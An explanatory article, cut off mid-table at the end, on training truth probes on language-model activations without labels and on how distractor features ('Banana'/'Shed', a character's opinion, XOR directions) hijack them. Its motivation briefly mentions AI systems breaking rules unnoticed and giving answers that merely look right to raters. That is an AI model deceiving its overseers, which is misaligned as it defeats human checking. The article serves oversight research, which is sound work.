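# Removing distracting features from activations before training a truth probe without labels

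## What is a truth probe trained without labels?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a statement) to estimate whether that statement is true. Most truth probes are trained on examples that people have labeled true or false. Since 2022, researchers have also trained them without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A probe trained this way can learn to detect some other feature of the text (a *distractor*) instead of truth, so a few methods edit the activations before training to try to remove the distractor.

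### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations.

One can treat such a list as the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. To find how far a point lies along a direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products: the activation (2, 1, −1) and the direction (1, 0, 3) give 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. A linear probe is hardly more than this. It consists of a direction θ, a constant b, and the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability:

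p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Training a truth probe without labels assumes that some direction separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They note that this assumption can fail, since it requires that the model can judge the statement and that it actually does so while processing the text.

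With labels, the usual way to find the direction is logistic regression, which adjusts θ and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Geometrically, it fits a flat boundary between the true examples and the false ones. Papers on label-free probes nearly always report logistic regression too, as a supervised ceiling that shows roughly how well a linear probe could tell true from false using the same activations if it were trained with labels.

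One reason to train a probe without labels is that people make mistakes, and a probe trained on their labels may learn those mistakes. Another is that nobody has labels for some questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of catching an AI system that breaks the law in ways a human would not notice. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) adds that a language model plausibly represents what people believe as well as what is true, and that human labels cannot be used to distinguish the two where people are wrong. Simply asking the model does not help either, because training on human text and human ratings can produce output that repeats common misconceptions or merely looks right to the rater.

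### One question, written twice

The label-free methods use *contrast pairs*. A contrast pair is one question written twice, once with each of two opposite answers, so that exactly one version is true. Burns and colleagues give an example based on a film review. The question "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?" is followed by "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. The first version is true and the second is false, but the method does not use this information. It requires only that the two answers cannot both be right, so pairs such as "yes" and "no" or "choice 1" and "choice 2" also work.

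The researcher runs both versions through the model and records each version's activations at its last token in a chosen layer. These are written x⁺ for the version with the positive answer and x⁻ for the version with the negative answer. Their difference, x⁺ − x⁻, is the *pair difference*.

The two versions differ in truth, but they also differ in a much more obvious way, namely in the answer word itself. Burns and colleagues remove the answer word by treating the positive and the negative versions as two separate groups and standardizing each:

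z⁺ = (x⁺ − μ⁺) / s⁺  and  z⁻ = (x⁻ − μ⁻) / s⁻

Here μ⁺ and s⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of all the positive activations in the dataset, computed separately for each coordinate, and μ⁻ and s⁻ are the same for the negative activations. This is *whole-set normalization*, which Laurito and colleagues call Burns-Norm. Burns and colleagues divide by a measure of the activations' average length instead of the standard deviation, and consider the division inessential. Canavan and colleagues only subtract the mean.

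To see what the subtraction does, suppose activations have just two coordinates. The first encodes the answer word (3 for "positive", −3 for "negative") and the second encodes truth (1 for true, −1 for false). If the dataset has as many favourable reviews as unfavourable ones, then μ⁺ = (3, 0) and μ⁻ = (−3, 0).

| Review | Answer appended | Activation | After subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
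| Favourable | positive | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Favourable | negative | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Unfavourable | positive | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Unfavourable | negative | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

The answer word is the same throughout each group, so subtracting the group mean removes the word's contribution. Truth varies within each group, so its contribution remains. The normalized pair differences are (0, 2) for the favourable review and (0, −2) for the unfavourable one.

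### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' main method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a linear probe on the normalized activations. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two versions of a question. Training consists in changing θ and b so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs. The CCS loss for one pair has two terms:

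consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would meet that demand perfectly and be useless, which is why the confidence term is there: it is small only if the probe gives at least one of the versions a probability near zero. The confidence term would not do alone either, since a probe could satisfy it by calling every statement false. Some cases:

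| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the positive answer is right, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and their average determines the prediction. For the pair (0.9, 0.2), the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "positive". Training can produce different probes from different random starting points, so Burns and colleagues run it ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss. None of these steps uses labels.

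The toy case also shows why activations must be normalized before the probe is trained. On the raw activations, a probe that used only the answer word (θ = (1, 0), b = 0) would assign σ(3) ≈ 0.95 to every positive version and σ(−3) ≈ 0.05 to every negative one, for a loss of about 0.002. A probe along the truth coordinate would assign 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of about 0.07. Since CCS minimizes this loss, it would favor the first probe, which answers "positive" to every review.

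The original loss has a small bias toward low probabilities. It gives (p⁺, p⁻) = (0.9, 0.2) a loss of 0.05 and (0.8, 0.1) a loss of 0.02, although both pairs miss a sum of one by the same amount. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by making the confidence term symmetric. The term uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.02.

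Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested how much each term matters by training probes on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and dropping the terms one at a time. On five datasets where full CCS reached 87 to 100% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 81 to 100% and the consistency term alone gave 60 to 70%. This is surprising because the method is named after consistency and motivated by it. Blocking the useless 0.5 solution by other means did not help, so the confidence term must do more than rule out that solution. Schouten and Bloem found that it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a great deal.

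### The same search by principal component analysis

The second method in Burns and colleagues' paper, *CRC-TPC* (contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component), looks for high variance directly. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to that one, and so on. Spread is measured by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. CRC-TPC applies the analysis to the normalized pair differences and keeps the top component, the unit-length direction w for which the variance of w·(z⁺ − z⁻) is greatest. It then puts questions whose pair difference scores above zero along w into one class and the rest into the other.

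In the toy case, the pair differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Their variance is 0 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, so the top component is the truth coordinate.

At first sight nothing connects this recipe with logical consistency. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, supplied the connection with a textbook identity. Let A be the score of the positive version along some direction, and B the score of the negative version. Then

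Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if A and B rise and fall together and negative if one rises as the other falls. The left side is therefore large when the scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence, and when they move in opposite directions, which resembles consistency. Along the truth coordinate of the toy case the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A feature with the same value in both versions, such as the length of the review, gives A = B, and everything cancels.

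### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all released by 2021, on ten datasets that covered sentiment, news topics, story endings, textual entailment and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of the two answers, and used about nine wordings of every question. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest. Their averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

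| Method | Uses labels? | Mean accuracy over five models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half fall on each side | No | 67.2% |
| CRC-TPC | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

On average, CCS beat the models' own answers by four points and fell 12.5 points short of the ceiling. Its accuracy also varied about half as much as theirs from one wording to another. Across models, CCS's accuracy ranged from 61.7% for GPT-J to 82.1% for UnifiedQA, and on RoBERTa it did slightly worse than the model's own answers.

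In the result that drew the most interest, Burns and colleagues put a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question. UnifiedQA's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe can find the truth when the model's output is false, but Burns and colleagues are cautious because a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect. The misleading prefix may have confused the model because it was unusual rather than because its answers were wrong.

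CCS scored barely a point higher than CRC-TPC, and Farquhar and colleagues infer that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the special loss may not be very important. But when Schouten and Bloem took the activations from the full stop after the answer instead of the answer word, CRC-TPC fell to between 51 and 56% on three datasets where the typical CCS probe scored 92% or more.

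In later evaluations, the accuracy of CCS varied widely by task. On Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem found accuracies of 99 to 100% for simple factual sentences, 87% for film reviews, and 54%, close to guessing, for a dataset of textual entailment. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 67% on school mathematics problems, 63% on a test of common misconceptions, and 53% on judging which of two replies is better, even using the best layer for CCS each time.

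### Which end is "true"?

All these accuracies depend on a separate step that decides which end of the probe's axis means "true". If training goes well, both methods find an axis with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other, but neither determines which end is which. Pairs with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same CCS loss, and the variance along a principal component w equals the variance along −w. In the toy case, the reversed probe would get every review wrong.

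Published evaluations use labels to decide which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues score the test set both ways and report the higher accuracy, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* does the same. Farquhar and colleagues express this rule as flipping the predictions if the accuracy is below 0.5. Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation with the higher *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and reversing the direction turns 0.75 into 0.25. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the choice of dividing line between "true"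 and "false".

The labels are used only to choose between the probe's two orientations, not to set its thousands of weights, but this choice affects how to interpret the reported accuracy. An accuracy reported as the better of the two orientations cannot fall below 50%. Random guesses on 400 test questions would average about 52% when scored this way. Farquhar and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues therefore also report results for probes with random weights as a baseline.

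For hard questions that nobody can answer, the probe's sign might be chosen using a few easy questions with known answers, provided that the same direction works for both. Burns and colleagues sketch a method that needs no known answers. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one of them must be false. Joining them with "and" therefore makes a false statement, and the end where the probe puts it is the false end. This works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions, and Burns and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, took up conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised, but the later evaluations by Farquhar, Canavan and their colleagues still used labels.

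## Why does such a probe learn the wrong feature?

Picking the right end of an axis helps only if the axis represents truth. Burns and colleagues expected it to, because they thought few features other than truth would satisfy the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy it. They also ran experiments in which probes learned to detect an irrelevant word or a fictional character's opinion instead of the truth.

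### Every yes/no feature can have zero loss

Take any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a film review has an odd number of letters. Write h = 1 for the questions that have the feature and h = 0 for the rest. Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues states that some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and predicts h for every question. The proof simply writes the probe down:

p⁺ = h  and  p⁻ = 1 − h

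Substituting these probabilities into the two terms of the loss gives

consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence: (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0, since h is either 0 or 1

Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot go below zero. The probe's prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h. For four reviews, a truth probe and a letter-counting probe compare as follows:

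| Review | Letters | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Letter-counting probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Odd | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Favourable | Even | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Unfavourable | Odd | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Unfavourable | Even | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The theorem holds because each term in the loss depends only on the probabilities for the two versions of a single question, not on the question's content or the probabilities for other questions. So (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good for every question. With 600 training questions, the number Burns and colleagues had for most datasets, 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings have zero loss, but only the correct one and the one with every label reversed correspond to truth.

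The letter-counting probe needs more than the letter count. A review has the same number of letters in both versions of its question, so a probe that responded only to the count would output (1, 1), for a loss of 2, or (0, 0), for a loss of 1. To reach zero loss, the probe must reverse its output when the answer word changes. This requires a direction that encodes the combination of the letter-count feature and the answer word (an interaction feature).

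A probe that ends in a sigmoid can approach probabilities of 0 and 1 but never output them exactly. Theorem 2 covers this case. For any probe, including a trained one, and any yes/no labelling of the questions, another probe produces that labelling with exactly the same loss. This second probe keeps the first one's probabilities wherever the first one's prediction fits the labelling, and elsewhere replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

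For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2), which predicts "positive", becomes (0.1, 0.8), which predicts "negative". Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, and its most extreme probability is 0.1 from 0 or 1, so both pairs have a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The two losses are equal only with the symmetric confidence term.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about which probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not show that training finds such a probe, or even that a linear probe could produce the required probabilities from real activations.

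The second gap gives little protection on the training questions. Six hundred questions yield 1,200 activations, and a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions has enough free weights to fit almost any labelling of them. Most of these labellings would be useless on new questions. A wrong feature can carry over only if the model represents it in a way that reverses when the answer word changes.

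Earlier work had suggested that such rivals exist. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger constructed several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth.

Since the loss does not single out truth, something else must determine which feature the probe learns. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the prompt, the training algorithm and the choice of model may influence this, but they see no robust argument that any of them favours truth. They conclude from their experiments that the probe tends to learn whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

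### Why prominent features have an advantage

Laurito and colleagues define a prominent, or "salient", feature as one where the pair differences vary a lot along its direction. EleutherAI's variance identity implies that scores along such a direction are confident and consistent, whatever feature the direction encodes.

Suppose truth contributes a score of 1 or −1 to each version of a question, and a distractor combined with the answer word contributes 3 or −3. The two versions have opposite scores in both cases.

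| Direction | Variance of the pair differences | CCS loss of a probe with a θ of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 0.07 |
| Distractor | 9 + 9 + 18 = 36 | 0.002 |

CRC-TPC picks the direction with the greatest variance, so here it is certain to pick the distractor. The argument is weaker for CCS. CRC-TPC compares directions of length 1, but CCS can make θ any length. If θ points along truth and has length 3, the scores become 3 and −3 and the loss is the same 0.002. At length 10, the loss is about two billionths. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero along either direction, so the identity alone does not determine which one CCS will find. Schouten and Bloem point out that the length does not affect accuracy either. Without a constant b, doubling θ doubles every score but does not change its sign.

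The probe probably learns a stronger feature instead of truth because training starts from small weights and stops after a limited number of steps (Farquhar and colleagues used 1,000). Near the start, a step along the stronger feature reduces the loss more than an equal step along truth. If two features are similar in strength, the random starting weights may determine which one the probe learns.

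Schouten and Bloem measured this pull on film reviews with Llama-2-7B, averaging results across 30 random starts. They compared the learned directions with the principal components of the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with this many dimensions. Probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average similarity of over 0.5 to the first component. Probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no similarity to the top components.

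Salience gives a feature an advantage, but CCS can still learn a weaker feature instead of a stronger one. It did so in the tests where CRC-TPC fell close to chance on activations from the full stop. In one of these tests, on sentences about the locations of cities, truth lay along the second principal component of the pair differences, which had an accuracy of 97%. The typical CCS probe still learned truth.

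### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues inserted distractors to see what probes learn in practice. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, one of the models from the original CCS study; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. The questions came from three datasets: film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and a choice between two topics for a short text (DBpedia).

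In each experiment, they trained probes once on an ordinary prompt and once on a modified one. Besides CCS and CRC-TPC, they tried k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two groups of nearby points. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

The first distractor was a random word added after the answer. Half of the questions had "Banana" and the other half had "Shed", and both versions of a question had the same word. For film reviews on Chinchilla, the label-free methods did well with the ordinary prompt, but the extra word reduced their accuracy at classifying the review's sentiment to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

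CRC-TPC and k-means did well when scored on whether they could tell "Banana" from "Shed". The CCS scores had two peaks across seeds, and with a substantial number of seeds the probe identified the word with 100% accuracy. The seeds changed only the probe's starting weights, so the same data and the same loss led to quite different probes.

The activations still contained information about truth. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the pair differences along their top three principal components, the points fell into two clear groups by word, and separated less clearly by sentiment. Logistic regression could still separate favourable from unfavourable reviews, but this is weak evidence. They report its accuracy on its own training data, where a probe with thousands of weights is almost certain to do well. Laurito and colleagues later obtained more convincing evidence, with 94% accuracy on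 held-out reviews using a smaller model.

The other datasets fit the idea that the probe learns the strongest feature. On DBpedia with Chinchilla, the correct choice lay along the first principal component and the random word along the second. CRC-TPC and k-means predicted truth well there, while CCS learned truth with some seeds and the random word with others. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the random words, although its CCS results also had two peaks. T5-11B gave results like Chinchilla's on reviews and BoolQ, but with lower accuracy. On DBpedia with T5-11B, no label-free method predicted either truth or the random word better than chance.

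### What Alice thinks

Text in real datasets is unlikely to end in "Banana" or "Shed", so the second experiment used a more realistic distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included the sentence "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers". After the review, it gave her opinion that the review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues chose this opinion at random, so it carried no information about the review. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers.

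With Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS results did not have two peaks. The results were similar in every Chinchilla layer examined. The effect was clear after one mention of Alice's opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several repetitions in T5-FLAN-XXL, perhaps because of its instruction training.

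It is tempting to say that these probes had learned what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues caution in a footnote that they may have learned something much simpler, namely whether two words in the prompt are the same:

| Alice's opinion | Answer appended | Do the words match? |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Yes |
| positive | negative | No |
| negative | positive | No |
| negative | negative | Yes |

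A probe that outputs 1 when the label matches what Alice says and 0 otherwise gives (1, 0) whenever she says "positive" and (0, 1) whenever she says "negative". Its loss is zero, and its prediction always agrees with Alice. A probe for her beliefs would give the same results, so we cannot distinguish the two from this experiment. Neither probe is useful for judging the review.

The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion about the text being classified. Each prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice picked the topic of a text. In the ordinary version, she was always right. In the modified version, she got both examples about companies wrong, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who always avoided saying "company". Half of the test questions were about companies, and the other half were about the other thirteen topics in DBpedia.

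Farquhar and colleagues oriented each probe using only the questions about topics other than companies. A probe that tracks the correct topic should score near 100% on every topic, while one that tracks Alice's answers should score near 100% on the other topics and near 0% on companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes followed Alice on companies, though the CCS probes as a group still did well on the other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means remained highly accurate on companies.

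This result has less support than the other two. T5-FLAN-XXL gave the correct topic under both prompts. With T5-11B, CCS was about 60% accurate on topics other than companies and much more accurate on companies, under both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the probe had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company, a distractor they had not inserted. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the Alice effect with smaller models.

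The prompt is also ambiguous about which claim the probe should judge. Each test question ended with the statement that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, then the version in which she gives the wrong topic for a company is true. A probe that followed her answers may therefore have classified the whole statement correctly without identifying the correct topic. That is still a failure for anyone who wants to know the topic, but a different one from detecting an irrelevant word instead of truth.

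### Is this a fault of CCS alone?

Methods that make no explicit use of negation fail in similar ways to CCS, which suggests that the CCS loss is not to blame and that a better loss may not fix the problem. Scott Emmons calculated from the tables of Burns and colleagues that CRC-TPC attains roughly 97 to 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite this comparison in support of their own findings. With ordinary prompts on Chinchilla, they found that CRC-TPC and k-means did as well as CCS or better overall, with less variation between seeds.

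In every case tested, CCS and CRC-TPC also gave the same answers to individual questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two methods with accuracies a and b and independent errors should agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions. For two methods that are each 80% accurate, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%.

That standard is fairly easy to meet, since two quite different methods would also meet it if both found truth and failed on the same hard questions. The experiments with inserted distractors provide stronger evidence, because CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means often made the same specific mistake in them. Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with further consistency requirements would avoid distractors as crude as "Banana" but remain vulnerable to others, such as the beliefs of characters that the model simulates.

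### Distractors in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a wider range of methods and more realistic data. They took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and chose one of the two solutions at random to alter. In one version of the dataset, a character in the prompt agreed with the chosen solution. In another, the chosen solution had extra punctuation, and in a third, it was in the past or future tense.

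| Feature added to one solution | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Drop of more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The methods included prompting the model for an answer and training a probe on labelled easy questions, so the damage isn't limited to probes trained without labels.

Another test used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched political leaning better. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components. Results were similar for online comments. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness,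 or better.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement, political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model than the features the prompts asked about. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from the same mistakes it is supposed to explain. A more direct test would be to first measure how much the pair differences vary along each feature's direction, then use that to predict which feature the probe will learn.

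Schouten and Bloem come closer to this by analyzing a distractor that nobody had planted. They used COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS had a median accuracy of 55% on it for activations from the answer word, little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem then ranked directions by how much more the pair differences vary along them than the activations do, and read the examples with the most extreme scores on the top direction.

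The two answers in each of these examples differed in mood. In one example, a host served dinner to his guests. One answer had the guests go hungry and the other had them be gracious, and the two lay far apart along this direction. The second direction in the ranking seems to track truth. It picked the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes (68%).

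## How does a distractor survive normalization, and how does clustering remove it?

The mood distractor in COPA differed between the two answers to a question, so it showed up in the pair differences. The "Banana" result is more puzzling. With many random seeds, CCS learned a probe that separated the two words perfectly, even though Farquhar and colleagues added the same word to both versions of a question. The word should therefore cancel out of x⁺ − x⁻. A probe that detected only the word would also give both versions the same probability, as with the letter count, so CCS training should not favor it.

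Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent truth, raised this objection when the paper appeared. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the probe had learned a combination of the added word and the answer, not the added word alone.

### Combining the added word with the answer

The combination Shah had in mind is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions is true. Here the conditions are that the added word is "Banana" and that the answer is "negative".

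| Added word | Answer appended | Does exactly one condition hold? | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | Yes | 1 |
| Banana | negative | No | 0 |
| Shed | positive | No | 0 |
| Shed | negative | Yes | 1 |

This is the zero-loss probe from Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem, with "Banana" as the yes/no feature, so the added word always determines its prediction.

Whole-set normalization does not remove the XOR feature. Half of the positive versions have "Banana" and half have "Shed", so the XOR is true for half of them and false for the other half. Its contributions cancel in the mean of the positive versions, so subtracting that mean does not remove them from the individual activations. The same is true of the negative versions.

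A linear probe can use the XOR only if the model gives it a direction of its own. To see why, suppose the activations had just two coordinates: a, which is 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed", and b, which is 1 for "negative" and 0 for "positive". A linear probe computes a score f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c, so

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

To detect the XOR, the probe would need negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The left side would then be negative and the right side positive, which is impossible because they are equal. The probe can detect "and" with the score a + b − 1.5, which is positive only when both conditions hold, and "or" with a + b − 0.5, which is positive when at least one holds.

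Shah suggested that a model might still represent the XOR of a and b along a third direction, separate from those for a and b, because later layers could then compute any yes/no function of a and b with a single linear step. He said that plots of the principal components supported this, but the paper did not include them.

### Do language models represent such combinations?

Marks found the idea so implausible that he ran experiments in 2024 to refute it, but he concluded that Shah was right. Laurito and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence for their method's assumption that a model can represent the XOR of two features as a separate direction.

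Marks used Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates, and 3,000 statements about the locations of cities. Half were plain and half were negated, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." He put "Alice:" before some and "Bob:" before the others, giving a statement and its negation the same name. He took the activations at the final full stop in layer 14 and used labels to train linear probes on 80% of the data.

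A probe could detect whether exactly one of "Alice:" and "not" appears in a sentence, even though there is no obvious reason for a model to track this. Marks reports perfect or nearly perfect probe accuracy for every XOR he tried.

One of his tests closely resembles whole-set normalization. He subtracted the mean of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same with the plain statements. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but probes could still detect the XOR of "not" with "Alice:" and with truth. Shah's account of what happened to CCS is the same, with the answer word in place of "not" and "Banana" in place of "Alice:".

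If the four combinations of two conditions are equally common, a probe must score above 75% to establish an XOR direction, because a probe for "at least one condition holds" already agrees with the XOR in three of the four cases. Marks's nearly perfect scores are well above 75%. However, when another researcher tried a similar experiment on a different model with 100,000 product reviews, probes scored over 90% on the single features but at most 75% on their XOR. This suggests that XOR directions are clearer in some models and datasets than in others.

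It is also unclear why models have these XOR directions. Marks considered whether they arise by chance, since a large network computes many functions of its input. He repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B with scrambled weights and concluded that chance was not the explanation. However, someone else found that XORs become linearly detectable in small networks with random weights if the input contains each feature several times. XORs may instead be by-products of circuits that compute more useful combinations.

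A model cannot have a direction for every possible XOR of its features. There are about 2ⁿ XORs of two or more features among n yes/no features, and a theorem by Forster implies that a space needs roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions to have a separating direction for each. With 5,120 dimensions, the limit is 24 features, and a language model surely represents more than that. The model must therefore have directions for some XORs and not others, and experiments are needed to find out which distractors combine with the answer word.

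### Why a weak combination can still win

In Marks's data, XOR directions were weaker than single-feature directions. The presence of "not" lay along the first principal component and the presence of "Alice:" along the third, while their XOR was visible only from the sixth component on.

He had expected ordinary probes to have trouble if XORs were as strong as single features. Let a = ±1 be the feature of interest and b = ±1 another feature. The XOR of two features coded as ±1 is their product, up to sign, so we can write the activation as (a, ab). If b = 1 in training, the examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the probe learns the direction (1, 1). If b = −1 in testing, the examples are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which both score zero, so the probe cannot tell them apart.

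If the single feature is twice as strong, the activation is (2a, ab) and the probe learns the direction (2, 1). The test example (2, −1) now scores 4 − 1 = 3 and (−2, 1) scores −3, so every prediction is right. This fits Marks's observation that a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked on statements beginning with "Bob:". Probes transferred less well from plain to negated statements.

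A combination with "Banana" could be the strongest feature in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues because they looked for strong directions among pair differences, not among the activations themselves. Subtraction cancels the topic of the review, its length, its style, and the added word, leaving only what changes with the answer word. Normalization then removes the answer word's own constant contribution. A combination that is minor compared with the topic of the review can be the largest feature left.

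Shah expected that without normalization, CCS would learn the answer word itself in nearly all of the experiments. Normalization removes the strongest direction, so CCS can then learn the next strongest one.

### Truth is also a combination with the answer word

The obvious remedy would be to remove every combination of the answer word with something else. Shah pointed out that this would remove truth as well. A version of a film-review question is true if the appended answer matches the sentiment of the review:

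| Sentiment of the review | Answer appended | Is the version true? |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | positive | Yes |
| Favourable | negative | No |
| Unfavourable | positive | No |
| Unfavourable | negative | Yes |

This matches the pattern in the "Banana" table, with a favourable review in place of the added word. CCS is meant to find this combination, so Shah saw no clear way to fix the problem with more normalization without also stopping CCS from working as intended.

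Let a = 1 if the answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let z = 1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed", and let t = 1 if the correct answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Then a·t is 1 for a true version and −1 for a false one, while a·z combines the answer with the added word. Both products change sign when the answer word changes, so a rule based only on that property cannot keep one and discard the other.

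But z and t are different features of the questions, so if the researcher can group the questions by z and not by t, normalizing each group separately removes a·z and keeps a·t.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation is the sum of five parts. Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, q stands for everything else about the question, and u is the direction of the added word.

| Part | In x⁺ | In x⁻ | In the pair difference | In the pair mean |
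|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the question | q | q | 0 | q |
| Answer word | s/2 | −s/2 | s | 0 |
| Added word | z·u | z·u | 0 | z·u |
| Added word combined with answer word | 1.5z·e₁ | −1.5z·e₁ | 3z·e₁ | 0 |
| Truth | 0.5t·e₂ | −0.5t·e₂ | t·e₂ | 0 |

Adding up the fourth column gives

pair difference = s + 3z·e₁ + t·e₂

We assume that the four cases of z and t are equally common and consider only centring, which subtracts means without dividing by standard deviations. Centring cancels the effect of the added word, as expected, but not the effect of its combination with the answer word.

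Centring over the whole set subtracts the average pair difference from each pair difference. That average is s, because z and t both average to zero. The table shows what remains along e₁ and e₂ after this step, next to the result of centring within each word group.

| Added word | Correct answer | After whole-set centring | After centring within each word group |
|---|---|---|---|
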